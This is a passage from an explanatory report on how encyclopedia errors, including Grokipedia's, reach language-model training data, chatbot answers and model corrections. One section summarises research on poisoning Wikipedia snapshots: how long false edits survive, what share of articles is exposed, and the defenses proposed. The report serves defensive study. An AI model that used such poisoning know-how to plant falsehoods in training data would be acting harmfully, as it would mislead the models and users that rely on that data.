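| AFCS in a general mix | 7 billion | 5% |

The last row comes from a test by Wang and colleagues, who replaced 5 billion of 100 billion tokens of general text with AFCS passages. Accuracy on one set of questions about obscure and popular subjects rose from 23.2% to 26.1%. This test was the closest of the experiments to ordinary practice, and it suggests that grounded text can improve accuracy even when it makes up only 5% of the training text.

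Dilution should weaken the harms too, but less for obscure facts, where the training data may contain no correct statements to counter a false one. The models' small size can also hide the problem. *It's All Training* cites estimates that a model can memorize between 2 and 3.6 bits of information per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore have more than a hundred times the capacity of the 594-million-parameter SYNTH model, and could memorize obscure wrong dates that the smaller one never learned.

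Grounded exercises helped models of several sizes from several groups, so they probably help larger models too. Models do better on their own facts than on Wikipedia's, but only finetuning experiments have shown this, and there is little reason to expect the same in the main stage of training. The experiments with implanted falsehoods show that a large model can deeply absorb a consistent mistake, but not how many repetitions this takes in a mix of trillions of tokens.

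No published experiment seems to have tested the question directly. To test it, a developer would train several identical models from scratch on the same full training mix, changing only the encyclopedia. One would get Wikipedia, another an encyclopedia that a model wrote from memory on the same subjects, a third the same machine-written articles after a check against outside sources, and a fourth no encyclopedia. The articles would have to be equally long, and the rest of the mix would have to exclude copies of Wikipedia, which would otherwise supply facts missing from the other encyclopedias.

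The researchers would also plant errors. They could change one date in each of 1,000 articles for one model and in a different 1,000 for another, so that each model served as a control for the other's errors. Asking both models about all 2,000 dates would show how many planted errors each had learned, and whether obscurity or repetition affected which ones it learned. Each model would then write the next edition of its encyclopedia, and a new model would train on that edition. Counting the planted dates that survived would show whether a second round of checking removes the first round's mistakes or passes them on.

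## What happens to errors after the text has been copied

Researchers can trace the errors they plant because they know which dates they changed, but nobody keeps a list of ordinary mistakes. When an editor corrects one on Wikipedia, the live article changes, but the correction doesn't change the snapshots, news stories and machine-written articles that already repeated the mistake, or the models trained on them.

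### Copies that keep reverted edits

Developers usually train on the snapshots of Wikipedia that Wikimedia publishes, not on the live site. Even a false edit that lasts only ten minutes on the site can stay in a snapshot permanently.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how much of Wikipedia somebody could use to deliberately get false text into training data. Without making any edits themselves, they used Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how long bad edits lasted. Editors undid half of them within about five minutes, about two-thirds within an hour and 90% within a day. They concluded that a deliberate false edit could have reached a snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other language editions, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

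These percentages measure exposure to attack and don't mean that 6.5% of articles contained planted text. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep an attacker well below their estimate, although the estimate also assumed only one attempt per article. The data are now more than four years old. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out and may have changed its procedure since.

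The figures for other languages matter because multilingual training sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. The multilingual version of BERT, an early Google language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. When a language has little other text online, there are also fewer correct sentences to offset a false one.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses for Wikipedia. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average and the copying takes 24 hours, the edit has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being live when its article is copied. The other is for Wikimedia to make a copy, hold it for a day, and add only the corrections that trusted editors made in that time. It would leave out other new edits because the latest ones would be unchecked. By the researchers' figures, lengthening the wait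 from five minutes to a day would cut the share of bad edits that survive from 50% to 10%.

A developer could get much of this benefit without Wikimedia's help by comparing a snapshot with the edit history of the following weeks and dropping any changes that editors had since undone. Neither kind of delay removes a hoax that no one has noticed.

The same paper describes a related problem with image datasets, many of which are lists of web addresses. The picture at an address can change after the list comes out. The remedy is a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Developers can check the hash when they download the picture, and six of the ten datasets in the study now publish them. A picture also fails the check after harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1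 million matched the originals. For an encyclopedia, a matching hash would confirm that a developer has the same text an auditor checked, though it wouldn't make the text more accurate.

### How an error acquires a source

An error can also return to the encyclopedia it came from with a footnote attached. Suppose the Wikipedia article on the Harrow Bridge gives the wrong year, 1887, without a source. A local reporter copies the year without crediting Wikipedia. A year later, an editor notices the missing footnote, finds the newspaper story and cites it. The article now seems to satisfy the verifiability rule. When somebody finds the correct year in the county history, two published sources disagree, and the wrong one is more recent.

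In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had invented the name as a private joke. Other websites repeated it, then British newspapers and an academic book. By 2014, when The New Yorker told the story, Wikipedia was citing a 2010 Telegraph article as its source for the name. An invented nickname can become real if enough people use it, but repeating a wrong opening date for a bridge doesn't make it correct.

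Editors can often catch circular citations by comparing dates, as *The source that borrowed from Wikipedia* (Notabilias, 2026) describes. If a newspaper gave the year as 1887 before Wikipedia did, the reporter must have found it somewhere else. If the story came later, it is worth checking. Notabilias is selling its services, but anyone can try the method. The method depends on Wikipedia's edit history, which shows when each claim first appeared. A developer whose dataset contains three undated documents that all give 1887 can't tell which came first.

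About two years passed before there was a source to cite for the coati's false name. Language models can speed up every step. A model that learned the wrong year can put it in a new article within seconds, and a machine-generated news site can reword that article without a reporter reading it. A reporter may also mistake Grokipedia's copy of Wikipedia's date for a second source.

Machine-written pages already serve as sources. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, or about one site in nine. The count doesn't show how many of those references support a false statement, or how many of the cited pages took their facts from Wikipedia. The rule against citing copies of Wikipedia is hard to apply because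 editors have few clues that a reworded page on a site that looks like a newspaper is a copy.

### Grokipedia in chatbots' answers

Chatbots can spread an encyclopedia's mistakes by looking it up, even if it isn't in their training data. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), written for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data, gives the best-known count of how often AI systems cite each encyclopedia. As of March 3, 2026, Ahrefs had recorded 24,914,778 citations of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1.

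Grokipedia's share is small, but it is large for a site with so few readers. Ahrefs estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many visits as Grokipedia. Per search visit, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. The citation counts come from Ahrefs' own database of prompts and answers, so they are better for comparing the two encyclopedias than for estimating how many people saw either one.

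Most citations of Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Far fewer came from AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results. Law thinks this is because AI Overviews draw heavily on pages that already rank well, and Grokipedia's average position in the results was about 41st, compared with 12th for Wikipedia. In earlier Ahrefs figures, reported by Storyboard18, Grokipedia was cited in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Microsoft Copilot answers, 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers.

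Journalists found the same thing by questioning chatbots. The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. The subjects included Iran's political structures and the historian Richard Evans. Gizmodo got similar citations from its own queries. The Verge reported that Grokipedia was a minor source overall but appeared to be growing, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

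Storyboard18 also reports that AI systems tended to use Grokipedia for niche or very specific questions. A mistake does the most harm on such questions, because a chatbot will find few other pages that contradict it and the user is unlikely to notice the error. Taha Yasseri, whose group compared the two encyclopedias, warned about such citations that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability", according to Trinity College Dublin.

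The March count may no longer describe Grokipedia's reach. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing firm, reports that the site's estimated search visits fell from 1.16 million a month in February to under 210,000 in April. DiResta and Robertson, however, cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits from all routes in June. By then Grokipedia had stopped revising its articles, so chatbots that cited it were using April's text. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025) still ranks Wikipedia second, behind only Reddit.

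Gizmodo's subheading described GPT-5.2 as "learning" from Grokipedia (the quotation marks are Gizmodo's). A citation shows only that the system fetched a page while answering. If OpenAI blocked the site, the citations would stop, but anything the model had learned from Grokipedia in training would remain. Public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI, Google or even xAI has trained a model on Grokipedia.

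The absence of a citation doesn't show whether an answer drew on a particular document. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that most of ChatGPT's answers to logged-out free users involved no search. Those answers came from what the model had already learned, and it can't reliably name the documents it learned from.

Outsiders could look for signs that a model was trained on Grokipedia by turning off its search and asking about an error that appears only there. If a model trained after the error appeared repeats it, and the same company's earlier model doesn't, the text probably reached the training data. The false story about Charlie Savage would be a poor choice, because his blog posts repeat it to debunk it. A wrong date that nobody has written about would be better, although an error that appears only once may leave no detectable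 trace in the model.

### Labels, dates and records

A developer who wants both encyclopedias in the training data can at least tell the model which is which. The usual method is to put the source's web domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of each document, so that the model learns to predict the text given that label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this, and *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites the benefit as a 33% speedup in training. Developers leave the labels out of the last part of training so that the model also works on text without them.

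The speedup measures efficiency, and a model can also learn falsehoods efficiently. *Metadata Conditioning* hypothesizes that the model may learn by itself to prioritize useful sources, but one of the paper's own results counts against this. When the researchers replaced the domains with model-assigned topics, such as "Technology leader biography", the average test score fell by only 0.1 points, to 56.6. A topic doesn't indicate whether a source is reliable, so much of the benefit may come from grouping similar documents. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* distinguishes more sharply between web addresses, which help training, and topics, which help steer what the model writes.

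Labels can also make models worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew exactly. Given a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse at working out that structure than models trained without them. With longer prompts, they caught up. If this carries over to ordinary text, training with labels might make models worse at handling short prompts, such as a one-line question about a bridge.

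The 33% figure can't show whether the model learned which source to trust, but a direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could invent two sources, one usually right and one usually wrong, that disagree about a few hundred dates. They could train one model on the text with source labels and another on the same text without them, then ask both models for the dates without including a label. If the model trained with labels gave the reliable source's answers more often, it would have learned to trust that source more.

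Even a model that had learned this would depend on accurate labels. A web domain is a crude label because it is the same for a Wikipedia article with 300 footnotes and for one that somebody pasted in from a chatbot an hour earlier. Grokipedia's notices that text came from Wikipedia would have been a useful, more specific label, but they disappeared from the articles that researchers followed.

Better records would help even if the model never saw them. Every version of a Wikipedia article has its own number and date. If a developer stores these with the text, software can later compare the training copy with the current article and list the claims that have changed. For the Harrow Bridge, the list would show 1887 replaced by 1878. The developer could then correct the text before training the next model, and ask the current model about each changed claim to find out which old errors it had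 learned.

Dataset documentation is rarely detailed enough to trace a single sentence. Even the unusually thorough report on Olmo 3 describes its dataset only as a whole. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a record of each item in a dataset with its hash, so that everyone can confirm they received the same data. Old versions also have to stay available after a correction, or nobody can tell what an earlier model was trained on. Grokipedia's rewritten edit log has already caused this problem for people studying its decisions.

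However, keeping records doesn't update copies that already exist. WikiBio, a dataset made from Wikipedia biographies, had more than 19,000 downloads by the time of Carlini's study, and correcting a biography on Wikipedia doesn't change those downloaded copies.

### Correcting a trained model

The surest way to remove an error from a model is to correct the training data and retrain the model from scratch. No developer will do that to fix one error, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact in a trained model.

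Knowledge editing makes a small, calculated change to the model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model to believe false baking temperatures, also tried this kind of edit. It did not implant the claims deeply, as measured by whether the model used them in related tasks and kept to them when challenged. Training on thousands of varied documents worked much better. The claims they inserted were false, and a true correction might take hold more easily if the rest of the model's knowledge supports it. That support would help more with the temperature for baking a cake than with the Harrow Bridge, about which the model knows almost nothing else.

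Further training also has a weakness, since Davidson and colleagues' models learned new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. Asking the models only when the bridge opened would not reveal this.

Unlearning aims instead to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. That suits private or dangerous material, where the developer wants no answer at all. Unlearning a wrong date is only half a correction, because removing 1887 doesn't teach the model 1878, and it may guess another year. Davidson's result applies here too, so to show that a falsehood is gone, a developer has to check both that the model no longer repeats it and that it no longer recognizes it as true.

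Correcting one fact by training needn't be expensive. Slocum's team used roughly 20 million tokens of documents to teach a model each falsehood. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations. One high-end AI chip could do that in several hours, though the documents would also have to be written. Fewer tokens might be enough, since the team wasn't looking for the minimum.

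Semnani and colleagues' results imply that English Wikipedia alone contains tens of millions of contradictory facts. Correcting ten million errors at 20 million tokens each would take 200 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the training mix for Olmo 3. Somebody would also have to find the errors and test for side effects afterward, such as the loss of accuracy about familiar facts that Dang and colleagues found.

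| Where the wrong year is | What corrects it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The live Wikipedia article | One edit with a footnote | Almost any reader |
| A snapshot | A newer snapshot | Each developer who has the old one |
| A chatbot's search results | Fetching the corrected page | The chatbot's operator, usually automatically |
| A trained model | Editing or more training, then tests | The developer, or anyone running a downloaded copy |

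A chatbot that searches can sometimes avoid repeating the error in its parameters, but the model can still write 1887 the next time it doesn't search.

Models that anyone can download are harder to fix, because their developer can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies already on other people's computers. The volunteer who corrected the Harrow Bridge article did it in a minute using a county history, but has no way to find out which models learned the old date. The developers of those models have no reason to look for the error unless somebody complains.
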